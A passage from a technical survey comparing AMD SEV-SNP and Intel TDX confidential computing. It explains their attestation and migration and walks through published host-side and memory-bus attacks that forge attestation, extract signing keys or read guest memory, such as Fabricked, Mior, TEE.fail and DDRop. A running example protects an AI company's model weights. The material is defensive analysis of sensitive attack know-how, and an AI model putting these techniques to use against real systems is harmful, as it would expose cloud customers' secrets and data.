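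The 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon Scalable processors offer cryptographic integrity, but sources differ on how commonly it is enabled. Aktas and colleagues present the MAC and the owner bit as alternatives on the 4th generation, while Misono and colleagues, who tested a 5th-generation machine, call the MAC the default. Since the host's BIOS activates memory encryption, a customer worried about physical tampering should ask the provider which integrity mode the host uses.

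### From launch to quote

The hypervisor builds a trust domain through a series of calls to the module:

1. It creates the trust domain and has the module set up its key.
2. It passes in the configuration, including whether the host may debug the guest.
3. It adds the boot image page by page. The module copies each page into private memory and adds its guest address to a running SHA-384 hash. Further calls add the contents in pieces of 256 bytes, so a 4 KB page takes 16 of them.
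4. It finalises the hash, which becomes the trust domain's build-time measurement, MRTD. The guest can now run, and MRTD can no longer change.

If the host changes a page or leaves its contents out of the hash, MRTD will not match the value the customer expects. But the boot image usually contains little more than a virtual BIOS and some empty memory, so MRTD does not cover software the guest loads later, including the operating system.

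For this later software, TDX provides runtime measurement registers (RTMRs). Software in the guest cannot set one of these registers to a value of its choice. It can only extend it:

RTMR(new) = SHA-384( RTMR(old), hash of the next component )

In the running example, the guest's firmware would extend a register with the hash of the kernel before starting it. The kernel would then do the same for the GPU driver and the model server. The company's key server can calculate the expected final value from the list of components. A malicious model server could add entries to the register but could not erase the record of its own loading. Each component must measure the next one before running it, because the register would not record a driver that the kernel loaded without measuring.

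When the company's key server asks for proof, the guest and the host produce it together:

1. The guest gives the module the hash of the nonce and its public key.
2. The module returns a local report containing this hash, MRTD, the RTMRs, the trust domain's attributes and the module's own measurement. The processor attaches a MAC, using a key that stays inside the processor.
3. The guest passes the report to the Quoting Enclave, a small Intel-signed program that runs on the same machine but outside the guest.
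4. The Quoting Enclave checks the MAC and signs the report's contents. The signed result is the quote, which goes to the key server.

The verifier should check the same kinds of things as for SEV-SNP, including that debugging is off. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) lists further fields, including the measurement of the module (MRSEAM) and its security version number. Intel raises this number when it fixes a vulnerability and can then mark machines with older versions as less secure during attestation. The customer decides whether to reject them.

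### Why a quote depends on SGX

The Quoting Enclave runs under SGX (Software Guard Extensions), an older Intel technology that protects a small part of one application instead of a whole virtual machine. TDX needs the enclave because the MAC on the local report can be checked only on the machine that created it. Checking a MAC takes the same secret key as creating one, so a remote verifier with the key could also forge reports. The enclave replaces the MAC with a digital signature, using a private key that the host cannot read.

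AMD's Secure Processor signs the attestation reports for SEV-SNP. For TDX, Intel reused the system of enclaves and certificates it had built for SGX. One enclave signs the quotes, and a second, the Provisioning Certification Enclave, certifies the signing key. Intel issues a certificate for the second enclave's own key, and the verifier can fetch it from an Intel service, along with lists of revoked certificates.

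The security of TDX attestation therefore depends on SGX. An attacker who steals a signing key from the Quoting Enclave can produce a valid quote for a trust domain that does not exist, even if the TDX module has no flaws. Researchers have extracted such keys by tapping the memory bus. Avoiding SGX does not remove the risk of key theft, since Shen and Qin extracted AMD's root seed. In February 2026 Intel published a draft specification for a quoting extension to the TDX module, which may be a step towards making quotes without SGX.

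### Live migration and partitioning

The original module could build and run a trust domain but not move it to another server. Providers move running virtual machines so they can repair or upgrade a server without interrupting customers. The hypervisor can copy an ordinary VM's memory directly, but it can only transfer a trust domain's memory in encrypted form, so the modules on both servers must handle the encryption and decryption.

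Version 1.5 of the module added this function. Each host starts a helper trust domain, the migration TD, and the two helpers check each other's attestation against a migration policy. They then exchange encryption keys that the TDX modules have generated. According to Swidowski and colleagues, the live migration has three phases:

1. The source guest keeps running while its module exports memory pages. The guest may change a page after its export, so the module may export the same page several times. The destination has to import the copies in order, or an old copy could overwrite a newer one.
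2. The source guest stops. Its module exports the processor state and any pages that have changed.
3. The destination guest starts. Pages that have not arrived yet can follow in any order, because the source can no longer change them.

The modules must also ensure that only one copy of the guest runs. Otherwise a host could keep a snapshot of the old guest running and feed it different inputs.

The guest plays no part in the migration and is not notified of it. In the running example, the company's key server checks one particular machine before releasing the weights key. After a migration, the decrypted weights are on a machine that the key server never checked. The company then relies on the migration TD having applied a suitable policy, which makes the migration TD part of the trusted computing base.

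Version 1.5 also introduced TD partitioning, which lets a trust domain run its own small hypervisor with up to three virtual machines beneath it. Like AMD's privilege levels, partitioning can separate a service such as a virtual TPM from the main operating system. The inner hypervisor can also handle the TDX-specific work for its virtual machines, so they can run operating systems that were never adapted to TDX.

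These features add to the trusted code. Swidowski and colleagues counted 34,862 more lines in version 1.5 than in version 1.0, of which 8,034 define metadata, processor settings and the state tables for migration. Every customer on version 1.5 has to trust the larger module, even those who never migrate or partition a guest. Audits by Google and Microsoft have found vulnerabilities in that version.

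### SEV-SNP and TDX compared

| | SEV-SNP | TDX |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enforcement point | The processor checks the Reverse Map Table after address translation, except when the hypervisor reads | The module checks each change to the private page tables; the processor then uses those tables and restricts private keys to SEAM |
| Trusted code outside the guest | Secure Processor firmware and processor microcode | TDX module, its loaders, MCHECK and other microcode, SGX enclaves for quotes, and a migration TD if the guest can migrate |
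| Key handling | The Secure Processor generates a key for each guest; the ASID selects it | The processor generates a key for each guest at the module's request; the HKID selects it |
| Memory integrity | Access checks only, with authentication tags for pages that the hypervisor moves to disk | Owner bit on each cache line; optional 28-bit MAC |
| Accepting a new page | The guest validates it; the contents stay as they were | The guest accepts it; the module fills it with zeros |
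| Software loaded after launch | The measured image has to verify it, or a service module can provide a virtual TPM | Runtime measurement registers record it, if the guest measures each component |
| Report format | Report of about 1 KB with a signature from the Secure Processor, using a key specific to the chip and its firmware versions | Local report with a MAC, which an SGX enclave converts into a signed quote |

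## Software attacks on SEV-SNP and TDX by the host

AMD and Intel both include a hostile hypervisor in their threat models for confidential VMs. These models therefore cover attacks that need only the host's software, though they may not cover a probe on the memory bus. Researchers have published many such software attacks. Most target the code that sets up the protection, the keys that sign attestation reports, or parts of the processor that the guest and host share, and hardly any break the encryption.

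A malicious host could get the company's 140 GB model in three ways. It could steal the weights key and decrypt the files it already stores. It could read the decrypted weights in the processor's memory on their way to the GPUs. Or it could forge an attestation report so that the company's key server sends it the weights key.

### Ciphertext that changes with the data

Because the memory encryption is deterministic, a hypervisor that can read ciphertext learns when a value changes. This exposes more than the saved registers that Cipherleaks recovered, and it defeats code written to resist side-channel attacks. A common routine in elliptic-curve cryptography works through a secret number bit by bit and swaps two values whenever the bit is 1. To hide the bit from anyone who measures time or watches addresses, programmers write both values back at every step, swapped or not. The hypervisor can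 still compare the ciphertext before and after the step, and if it has not changed, the bit was 0.

In the running example, the secret number might be the private key that the VM generated for its attestation report. A host that recovered it could decrypt the weights key. The weights are a poor target because a 16-byte block holds eight of them, which allows too many combinations for a dictionary, and the VM usually writes each block only once.

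AMD first changed how the processor saves registers, mixing in fresh randomness each time a guest stops. For the rest of memory, it relied on developers to write code that does not produce repeated ciphertext. Ciphertext hiding is more thorough because it stops the hypervisor from reading a guest's ciphertext. It needs a Zen 5 processor and the host has to switch it on, but a customer can require it in the guest policy and confirm it in the attestation report. On Zen 3 and Zen 4 servers, protection still depends on how well the guest's cryptographic library avoids repeated ciphertext. TDX already hides ciphertext from outside software, which closes this channel to the hypervisor.

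### Moving a guest's stack pointer

A running program keeps local variables and return addresses in a region of memory called the stack. A register called the stack pointer marks the top of the stack. Programs change this register constantly, so AMD's processors have a dedicated circuit, the stack engine, to speed up the changes. In *StackWarp* (2026), Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security showed that a hypervisor can use this circuit to move the stack pointer inside an SEV-SNP guest.

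The cause was a control bit that AMD had not documented. According to The Hacker News, a security news site, an attacker who runs a thread on the same processor core as the guest can use the bit to shift the guest's stack pointer. The guest then reads the wrong variable or returns to the wrong place in its program. The Reverse Map Table does not block the attack because the hypervisor never writes to the guest's memory. SEV-SNP's designers had assumed that the hypervisor's processor settings could not change the results of a guest's computations.

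The researchers recovered an RSA-2048 private key from a single faulty signature. They also bypassed the password checks of OpenSSH, a remote login program, and sudo, which grants administrator rights, and ran their own code in the guest's kernel. An attacker with that access to the company's VM could read the weights key, the weights and every prompt. The attestation report would not reveal the attack, because the launch digest covers only the VM's initial state. Removing remote login from the image would block only one of these routes.

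The flaw, CVE-2025-29943, affects the EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 series. AMD released microcode for it in July and October 2025, and the researchers disclosed it publicly in January 2026. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists the microcode versions that a verifier should require. Zhang also advised operators to consider turning off hyperthreading, which lets two threads share a core, for VMs with high integrity requirements. A customer can enforce this by setting a guest policy that prevents the VM from running with hyperthreading on.

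CacheWarp (CVE-2023-20592), an earlier attack from the same institute, had a similar effect but worked by making the processor discard some of the guest's recent writes, so the guest continued with old values. Both attacks first break the guest's integrity, then use the resulting errors to obtain its secrets.

### A page-owner table that was never filled in

The Reverse Map Table is stored in ordinary memory, and its own entries protect it from the hypervisor. *RMPocalypse* (Schlueter and Shinde, 2025) calls this a Catch-22, because no entries exist to protect the table while the processor is still building it. AMD relies on the Secure Processor to protect the table during this stage, and no other component should be able to write to that memory until the table is ready.

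Three attacks from ETH Zurich target the set-up of the Reverse Map Table. The first, *RMPocalypse* (2025), exploits the fact that the main processor cores could still write to part of the table during set-up. It affects every processor generation that supports SEV-SNP, from Zen 3 to Zen 5. SecurityWeek lists it as CVE-2025-0033, with a severity of 6.0 out of 10.

The second attack, Fabricked, changed where memory requests go without targeting the cores. A network inside AMD's chips, the Infinity Fabric, carries requests between cores, memory and devices. Its routes vary between server models, so the BIOS sets them at every boot and then triggers a lock by the Secure Processor. AMD's threat model treats the BIOS as malicious, but the routes were locked only if the BIOS triggered the lock. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with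 'Fabricked'* describes a second flaw, in which the chip applied the routing rules for devices to the Secure Processor's own memory requests. Together, these flaws let a malicious BIOS misroute the writes that should have built the table so that they were lost, while SEV-SNP still reported a successful start.

Once the hypervisor controlled the table, the researchers could switch on debugging for a VM that had already passed attestation, and the firmware then decrypted the VM's memory for the host. They also made a malicious image pass as a trusted one. The attack worked every time and needed no code inside the victim VM. Against the company, debugging would expose the weights in processor memory and the weights key, and a forged measurement would cause the key server to release the weights key to a VM the host had written.

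The researchers reported Fabricked in August 2025. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists fixes for its server processors dated between 26 November and 15 December 2025. The details became public in April 2026 as CVE-2025-54510. The researchers had confirmed the attack on Zen 5, but AMD also patched Zen 3 and Zen 4.

Mior, the third attack, became public in November 2026. *Mior* (2026) describes it as corrupting the routing again, but this time the writes did not vanish. The team believes that the Secure Processor reads the table back to check it, so they redirected its requests to the memory of a graphics card they controlled, which could return the expected values. The check passed, while part of the real table, including the entry that guards the table itself, stayed uninitialised. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports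 that the attack on a VM's memory succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. In a separate test, the team copied a harmless VM's measurement into a malicious VM, whose attestation reports then described the harmless image.

Ciphertext hiding was on in both tests but did not help, because the hypervisor used the Secure Processor's debug commands to do the decryption rather than trying to interpret ciphertext.

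Mior needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, and a PCIe device such as a graphics card. The host in the running example meets the last condition because it has eight GPUs. The team tested one EPYC 9135, a Zen 5 chip, and considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected. AMD lists SEV firmware for Mior dated 12 August 2026, but planned to give server makers the platform firmware only in December, after publication.

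Mior also worked on firmware from before the Fabricked fix, which supports the team's claim that the two flaws are separate. All three attacks still share a cause, because the Secure Processor has to build the table in memory that it reaches through a system that hostile firmware has just configured. AMD can fix each flaw as researchers find it, but a lasting fix would require the Secure Processor to verify the routing itself. In February 2026, AMD disclosed a flaw in the SEV firmware, CVE-2025-29948, that does not depend on start-up and could let a hypervisor bypass the table's protections (AMD, 2026).

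### The seed behind Milan's attestation keys

To extract the root seed from Milan processors, Shen and Qin first had to run their own code on the Secure Processor. They started from a flaw in how the chip's permanent boot code decrypts firmware. AMD had disclosed the flaw in 2021 (CVE-2021-26315) without technical details, and nobody had shown publicly that it was exploitable.

This step alone should not have been enough, because AMD designed the versioned key to withstand an attacker who controls old firmware. The root seed is stored in fuses, tiny elements on the chip that the manufacturer sets permanently. Shen and Qin found by reverse engineering that AMD had blocked software from reading the sensitive fuses but had not properly blocked writing to them. They used this flaw in two independent attacks. One made the chip accept firmware signed with their own key and marked with a higher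 version number. The other recovered the seed bit by bit through a side channel.

An attacker with the seed can sign a report for any image at any firmware version. In the running example, the host would not need to start a confidential VM. It could generate its own key pair, put the company's expected measurement in a report and sign it. Every certificate would be valid, so the host would receive the weights key. The seed belongs to one chip, but that limits the damage very little because the host chooses which of its chips to attack.

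Shen and Qin tested EPYC 7413 processors and claim the result only for Milan. They told AMD about the first stage on 6 January 2026, and AMD asked them to keep it secret until 12 May. They reported the fuse problem on 8 April. A firmware update cannot replace a seed already in the silicon or take back an extracted copy. The safest response for a customer is to refuse Milan altogether, which a key server can do because AMD certifies each processor family under its own root key.

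AMD processors also had a flaw in how they verified signatures on microcode, the updatable low-level instructions inside the main cores. Google researchers found in 2024 that the flaw let a server's administrator load malicious microcode (CVE-2024-56161). AMD warned that this could compromise both the confidentiality and the integrity of an SEV-SNP guest, according to The Hacker News.

### Secrets left in the cache

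Processors guess ahead to save time, and when a guess is wrong they undo its results but may leave traces in the caches. Attacks that read these traces are called transient execution attacks. AMD processors use a short hash of the address to predict which slot of the first-level data cache holds the data, before they confirm the full address. Two addresses can have the same hash, so the processor may briefly use data from the wrong one. In July 2025, AMD disclosed Transient Scheduler Attacks, a group of flaws based on this and similar behaviour.

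*SKYFALL*, from a team at ETH Zurich and Google, showed that the processor also computes these hashes for physical addresses and for its own internal memory. This matters because the processor reads a guest's saved registers through a physical address when it starts the guest. According to The Hacker News, if the hypervisor makes the start fail, part of the saved state is already in the cache, the usual clean-up does not happen, and the hypervisor can sample what is left.

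The team recovered register values and a disk-encryption key. To get the key, they altered the test VM's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. A real attacker could not alter the kernel, but could use SEV-Step, which runs a guest one instruction at a time, to stop at the right moment. The demonstration is therefore a little weaker than a full theft from an unmodified VM. However, the company's VM would be unusually exposed because it decrypts 140 GB of weights when it starts, which passes key material through its registers again and again. Sampling the weights would be slow, and pointless once the attacker had the key.

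AMD assigned the weakness CVE-2026-40671. It dated its microcode fix 12 August 2026 and planned platform firmware for server makers for November. The weakness also exposed decrypted microcode patches and the protected memory of system management mode, a privileged mode that firmware uses.

Host software can also extract secrets from a guest by reading the processor's energy use through an interface called RAPL. In PowerHooK, as AMD describes it, an attacker repeats a stretch of the victim's code many times to average out noise in the readings and extract AES key bytes. AMD regards this as another way to exploit known vulnerabilities and notes that it depends on access to RAPL. The guest policy can require the host to turn RAPL off.

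### Three reviews of the TDX module

Google and Microsoft have each reviewed the TDX module's source code with Intel's cooperation. Google's 2023 review, by Aktas and colleagues, confirmed 10 vulnerabilities before TDX reached general use. One, in the loader, would have let a malicious host run its own code with the loader's privileges and so undermine the module before it was loaded.

*Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel* (Hania, Villard and colleagues, 2024) covers version 1.5 of the TDX module, which added live migration. Over four months, the reviewers examined 29 possible lines of attack and confirmed six vulnerabilities. Three of them broke the module's core security guarantee by letting an attacker forge attestation data or take over the module completely.

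During a TDX migration, the protection of a guest's attestation data depended on the migration TD, the helper that exchanges the transport keys. But a customer could judge the migration TD only from that same attestation data. A host could therefore supply a malicious migration TD and alter a guest's recorded measurements in transit, and the receiving module would later attest to the altered values. The host could do this with a single server by exporting and importing the guest on the same machine. Forbidding migration did not protect the customer, because the module checked for permission when exporting a guest but not when importing one.

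In the running example, the host would have passed off its own trust domain as the company's and obtained the weights key. Intel fixed this in version 1.5.05 by making the field that identifies the migration TD always show the one on the receiving side, so a malicious migration TD appears in the report. A related flaw let the host attach a malicious migration TD to a guest that had already passed attestation. Intel disabled the feature that caused it, which had let a host reattach a migration TD by its identifier instead of its measurement.

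The other findings were more ordinary. The module skipped some sanity checks on imported data and mishandled a tracing feature's registers when switching between host and guest. The sixth flaw affected the availability of ordinary hypervisors on TDX servers, not the secrets of trust domains.

Google's second review, by Swidowski and colleagues, ran for five months in 2025 and also looked at version 1.5. It found five vulnerabilities, and Network World's *Intel says Google engineers spotted Xeon vulnerabilities* (2026) also reports 35 lesser weaknesses, bugs and possible improvements. Four of the vulnerabilities could leak the module's own confidential memory to a malicious hypervisor or guest. The fifth, CVE-2025-30513, let a hypervisor take over a trust domain completely.

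That flaw let the host turn a trust domain that permitted migration into one that permitted debugging. Intel (2026) classes it as a race condition, a fault whose outcome depends on timing. The module checked the guest's attributes before using them, and the host could change them in between. Such gaps can easily arise in migration code because, as Swidowski and colleagues explain, importing a guest takes long enough for the module to pause for interrupts, hand control back to the hypervisor and resume later.

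The host could start a migration at any time after the company's key server had checked that debugging was off and released the weights key. The guest would not notice, and the host would end up with a debuggable copy of it. The host could then read the weights in processor memory and the weights key without forging anything. A trust domain that did not allow migration was not exposed to this flaw, and the attestation report shows whether migration is allowed.

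Intel published its advisory on 10 February 2026, and the fixes are in module versions 1.5.24, 1.5.25 and 2.0.14, depending on the platform. Google found no sign that anyone had exploited the five vulnerabilities against its customers.

In August 2026, Intel (2026) disclosed an authentication fault in the TDX module that software inside a trust domain could exploit. Intel published two more advisories that month for Xeon 6 processors. One covers an overlap between protected memory ranges that an attacker in system management mode could use to gain privileges, and the other covers access controls too coarse to prevent an information leak. In November, *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reported critical flaws in TDX software among more than 200 vulnerabilities that Intel and AMD had disclosed.

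### Running a trust domain one instruction at a time

A hypervisor can interrupt a guest after every instruction by setting a very short timer. The attacker can then take a measurement after each instruction, which makes faint side channels usable, though the interruptions alone reveal no data directly. SEV-Step made this method practical on SEV-SNP, which leaves guests to defend themselves.

Intel built a defence against single-stepping, in which the host interrupts a guest after each instruction, into the TDX module. If a guest stops suspiciously soon after it started, the module lets it run a random number of further instructions before returning control to the host. TDXdown, an attack that researchers at the University of Lübeck published in 2024, got around this in two ways. The module relied on elapsed time to detect stepping, so a host could slow the processor down until a single instruction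 took as long as a normal run. The defence also leaked how many instructions the guest had executed, which was enough to attack signing code whose instruction count depends on a secret number.

Intel revised the check, but in 2025 TDXploit found new ways to bypass it and combined them with cache attacks. Both vendors exclude most side channels from their security guarantees, so these results defeat only an additional safeguard. The company's signing keys would be at risk if the code using them ran differently depending on their values. A host that obtained the key for the company's web service could pose as that service and collect users' prompts. The weights are much less exposed because the code that copies them does the same thing whatever their values.

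### Patches, and what a verifier can see

| Finding | Fix | Public | What a verifier can check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StackWarp | Microcode, July and October 2025 | January 2026 | Microcode version; a policy that forbids hyperthreading |
| Fabricked | Platform firmware, November and December 2025 | April 2026 | SEV firmware version, plus a mitigation flag on Milan |
| Milan root seed | No update can replace the seed | May 2026 | Only that the chip is a Milan |
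| Mior | SEV firmware, August 2026; platform firmware planned for December | November 2026 | SEV firmware version |
| SKYFALL | Microcode, August 2026; platform firmware planned for November | November 2026 | Microcode version |
| Microsoft's TDX findings | Mostly in module versions up to 1.5.05 | August 2024 | Module's security version number |
| CVE-2025-30513 | Module 1.5.24, 1.5.25 or 2.0.14 | February 2026 | Module's security version number; whether migration is allowed |

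Neither vendor is clearly faster at fixing vulnerabilities. AMD took three to four months to release fixes for Fabricked. Google found CVE-2025-30513 sometime between April and September 2025, and Intel had a fix by February 2026. The two response times are not quite comparable, because Intel's engineers were working with the reviewers and may have started on a fix before the review ended.

TDX has an advantage in deploying fixes because a provider can replace the TDX module while guests are running. AMD also allows live updates of SEV firmware and microcode, but it delivered the Fabricked fix only as platform firmware. Server makers must include that firmware in a BIOS update, which requires a reboot.

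With both SEV-SNP and TDX, customers can check whether a fix is installed from the version numbers in attestation reports. AMD's bulletins state the minimum version that includes each fix. For Fabricked, that is version 5 of the SEV firmware on the EPYC 9005 series and version 28 on the 9004. Intel may follow a fix with a process it calls TCB recovery. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, operators have to install the new components so that relying parties can confirm the update through attestation. According to Swidowski and colleagues, whether Intel starts a recovery depends on the severity of the flaw and other factors, so a careful customer should set its own minimum version and not rely on Intel's status alone.

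Checking the firmware version in an attestation report protects against forged reports only if the attacker cannot forge the version too. In Fabricked, the host changed a VM's measurement, but the Secure Processor still signed the report with a key that depends on the firmware actually running, so the host could not make old firmware pass as a newer version. In the TDX migration flaw, the host similarly rewrote the guest's records but not the module's. A key server that required a patched version would have rejected the reports from both attacks. The check fails on Milan, where an attacker who has the root seed can also forge the version number.

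None of this helps before a fix exists. A few people knew about Fabricked between August and late November 2025, and during that time customers could not have blocked it by requiring any particular version number.

### Why the number of attacks does not rank the two

SEV-SNP has more named attacks than TDX, but that does not show that TDX is safer, because names and identifiers do not match up with distinct kinds of failure. RMPocalypse, Fabricked and Mior all exploit failures at the same point in the boot process, while three of the six TDX flaws in Microsoft's review share a single identifier, CVE-2023-47855. Grouped by kind of failure, AMD's list would be much shorter: repeated flaws in setting up the page table, shared processor parts that leak or corrupt data, poor protection of the signing seed, and weak checks on firmware and microcode. Intel's list would include side channels and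 flaws in the TDX module's own logic, above all in migration.

Researchers also searched the two systems differently. Most of the TDX findings came from invited reviewers who had the source code and could consult Intel's engineers. Shen and Qin describe AMD's Secure Processor as a black box that they had to reverse-engineer. Access to hardware also matters, and SEV-SNP reached the market about two years before TDX. Google's first TDX review team had no TDX machine to test on, but its second team did. A long list of findings may therefore reflect how many people looked and how easily they could do so.

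Severity scores are no better as a tie-breaker. StackWarp let a host run code inside a protected guest, yet it scored 4.6 out of 10 according to The Hacker News and 3.2 according to TechRadar's *AMD CPU users beware*. Microsoft's attestation forgery scored 6.0, which is rated medium. CVSS, the usual scoring system, lowers a flaw's score if the attacker already needs high privileges. That makes sense for an ordinary server, but a confidential VM is meant to protect against attackers who already have those privileges.

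The lasting effects of flaws are a better basis for comparing SEV-SNP and TDX than the number of flaws. Most of the attacks on either product can be fixed with an update, and a key server can then require the updated version. An update cannot fix the theft of Milan's seed, so for a company choosing a server, the theft matters more than all the medium-severity entries on both lists. It is a reason to avoid that generation of AMD processors, but it is not evidence that Intel's design is sounder.

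## Attacks through the memory bus

The attacks in the previous section needed only control of the host's software. Since late 2024, researchers have published five more that also need a few minutes of physical access to the server. They target the memory modules or the memory bus, the wires that carry data between the modules and the processor. In all five, the attacker also controls the hypervisor, as AMD and Intel already assume.

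An attacker with a probe on the memory bus sees only ciphertext. But the encryption is deterministic and has no freshness check, so the attacker can work out what repeated ciphertext means, or put back stale data that the VM then acts on.

### BadRAM: two addresses for one memory cell

Each memory module has a small chip that stores its capacity, which the BIOS reads at boot. In BadRAM, the attacker changes the stored capacity so that the module appears larger than it is. If a 64 GB module reports 128 GB, the processor will also use addresses in the upper half, which have no memory cells of their own, and the module will access cells in the lower half instead. The addresses at 10 GB and 74 GB then lead to the same cell and are called aliases.

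SEV-SNP's Reverse Map Table records who owns each physical address, but not which memory cells the address reaches. Suppose the pages at 10 GB and 74 GB share the same cells, and the table assigns the first to the company's VM and the second to the hypervisor. The processor allows the hypervisor to write to 74 GB, which overwrites the VM's page. The hypervisor can therefore restore an old copy of the settings page, with prompt logging on. The VM reads the page at its usual address, so the table shows no mismatch.

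According to Wilke's dissertation, the attack also produced forged SEV-SNP attestation reports. The Secure Processor keeps each VM's launch digest in encrypted memory. A host can save the digest's ciphertext while launching the company's genuine image, then restore it while launching its own image.

SEV-SNP protected neither the integrity nor the freshness of memory against BadRAM, because it relied on access checks that the attack's memory aliases bypassed. AMD has since added a check for aliases at boot, and the attestation report shows whether it completed. BadRAM did not work against TDX, because Intel's start-up code looks for aliases.

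An attacker can sometimes rewrite the chip without opening the machine. In August 2026, researchers at the universities of Birmingham and Durham described "Download More RAM", which does this with a script on modules that lack write protection. They estimate that the affected product lines make up more than half of the high-performance consumer memory market, according to Help Net Security's *Windows 11’s strongest security defenses can be bypassed without a screwdriver* (2026). The researchers attacked Windows 11, not SEV-SNP or TDX. But on a server with unprotected modules, a rogue administrator could create aliases remotely, and the check at boot would be the main obstacle.

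### WireTap: a dictionary of ciphertexts

WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, records memory traffic without changing anything in memory. The attacker captures the traffic with an interposer fitted to a DDR4 module, the generation of server memory before today's DDR5. Keysight (2025) puts the cost of the setup at about $1,000. The recordings let the attacker build a dictionary of ciphertexts, as Cipherleaks did from software.

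Cryptographic code often produces data with few enough possible values for this to work. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, a poster on the group's later attack, show how this can reveal a signing key. An ECDSA signature uses a secret number k, which the code multiplies by a fixed public point on a curve. To save time, the code first fills a table with small multiples of that point. If it handles k four bits at a time, the table has 16 entries, and a 256-bit k takes 64 lookups. The attacker learns the ciphertexts for the 16 entries and matches each lookup to one of them, which gives k. The private key d then follows from the signature:

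s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n, so d = r⁻¹(s·k − h) mod n

Here r and s are the two halves of the signature, h is the hash of the signed message, and n is a public constant of the curve. The attack needs only one observed signature.

WireTap used its dictionary to extract attestation keys from SGX on third-generation Xeon processors. Those processors do not support TDX, and the paper does not demonstrate the attack on SEV-SNP. An integrity check would not have stopped the attack because the attacker alters nothing. The missing protection was randomised encryption, with a fresh value for each write.

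### Battering RAM: aliases after boot

AMD checks for memory aliases at boot, so an attacker can evade the check by introducing them later. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built an interposer for under $50 that passes traffic unchanged while the server starts. The attacker later switches it to redirect protected addresses to memory that the attacker controls. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack, Battering RAM, affects all DDR4 systems that rely on this kind of protection.

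The attack did more damage to SGX than to SEV-SNP. Server versions of SGX encrypt all enclaves with one key, so an attacker can redirect a victim's ciphertext into their own enclave and read the data there. SEV-SNP prevents this by giving each VM its own key, but the attacker could still replay old ciphertext and falsify attestation. As with WireTap, there was no TDX system to attack, since TDX arrived with DDR5. The memory encryption provided neither integrity nor freshness, and the boot-time check could not make up for this because the memory layout changed after it ran.

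KU Leuven (2025) says the attack leaves no trace, and suggests that data-centre maintenance staff or a government surveillance programme could get the necessary access.

### TEE.fail: reading DDR5

Earlier research had estimated the cost of tapping a memory bus at about $170,000. In October 2025, the WireTap group published TEE.fail, which reads DDR5 traffic with second-hand equipment that costs less than $1,000 and, in one version, fits in a briefcase. The probe reads only one of the server's memory channels, so the attacker uses the host's operating system to place the target data on that channel and force it out of the processor's caches.

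On a TDX server, Chuang and colleagues extracted the key of the Provisioning Certification Enclave, which certifies the keys that sign quotes. The server had Intel's "UpToDate" attestation status, meaning that it had all the required fixes. With the extracted key, they could certify their own signing keys and produce valid quotes for trust domains that did not exist. An attacker can do this on any computer, even one without an Intel processor. Requiring the latest firmware does not help, because the quote correctly describes a fully patched machine. Intel (2025) lists the affected processors as 4th and 5th generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6.

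The SEV-SNP test used a Zen 5 processor with ciphertext hiding on, which stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory but does not stop a probe on the bus. The team recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, even though its signing code is constant-time, meaning that its timing does not depend on the key. These keys belonged to software inside the VM and not to AMD's Secure Processor, so the result does not by itself allow anyone to forge SEV-SNP reports. It does put at risk the keys that a company keeps in its VM, such as the one that identifies its web service to users.

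The researchers also attacked Secret Network, a blockchain service that keeps a shared master key inside SGX enclaves. They obtained the key by reading the service's enclave, so better protection for Intel's own enclaves would not be enough either.

### A language model outside the protection

TEE.fail also affects GPUs, although its probe is not attached to the GPU. A GPU in NVIDIA's confidential computing mode produces its own attestation report, but the report does not identify the VM that uses the GPU. Chuang and colleagues found that they could pass off a report from a GPU in another computer as their own.

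The researchers tried this on dstack, a tool from Phala Network for running applications inside TDX. They used the forged quote to attest the processor and the borrowed report to attest the GPU. Two applications, a host for programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any protection. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, quotes the researchers as saying the attacker does not need to own a GPU.

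In the running example, the company's key server would receive a valid quote with the expected measurements and a valid GPU report, then send the weights key to an ordinary machine. The attacker could decrypt all 140 GB of weights and read every prompt users sent to the fake service. Composite attestation, which checks the processor and GPU together, is weak protection if the processor's evidence is forged. NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls, along with trust controls such as those in TDX, reduce the risk to GPUs.

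### DDRop: writes that never arrive

DDR5's redesigned command format makes Battering RAM's redirection impractical. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed that an attacker could instead drop writes to DDR5 memory. An interposer makes the module discard a chosen write and hides the error from the processor, so the old ciphertext stays in place and decrypts normally.

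DDRop's parts cost $159, and someone can install the board in minutes. The board runs at full speed, whereas TEE.fail's equipment had to slow the memory bus, which made the change easier to notice. After installation, the attacker works entirely through software and does not need a bug in the victim VM.

If an attacker drops the write that turns off the company's prompt logging, the VM could go on reading the old setting and leave logging on. TDX's optional MAC does not catch this because it cannot detect replay.

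The researchers went further on TDX by attacking the private page tables. The TDX module prepares each new table by filling it with empty entries. DDRop drops those writes, so the table keeps entries that the attacker prepared in advance. The attacker can then map memory in their own trust domain to any physical address, and the method works every time. What this allows depends on the integrity mode:

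- **Logical integrity**, TDX's default mode according to De Meulemeester and colleagues, lets the attacker corrupt another trust domain's control data. The attacker writes with the wrong key, so the data decrypts to noise, and each attempt has a 50% chance of switching on the debug flag. Five attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. The host then copies the victim's memory through the normal debug interface and restores the original ciphertext. The victim keeps running, and its attestation status does not change.
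- **Cryptographic integrity** blocks this because the MAC exposes writes made with another trust domain's key. But the attacker can still change their own trust domain, whose key they are entitled to use. They launch a backdoored image and overwrite its launch measurement with that of a legitimate one. The TDX module then reports the false measurement as genuine.

The runtime measurement registers would not protect the company from the second attack, because the backdoored image can extend them with the hashes of the software it is imitating.

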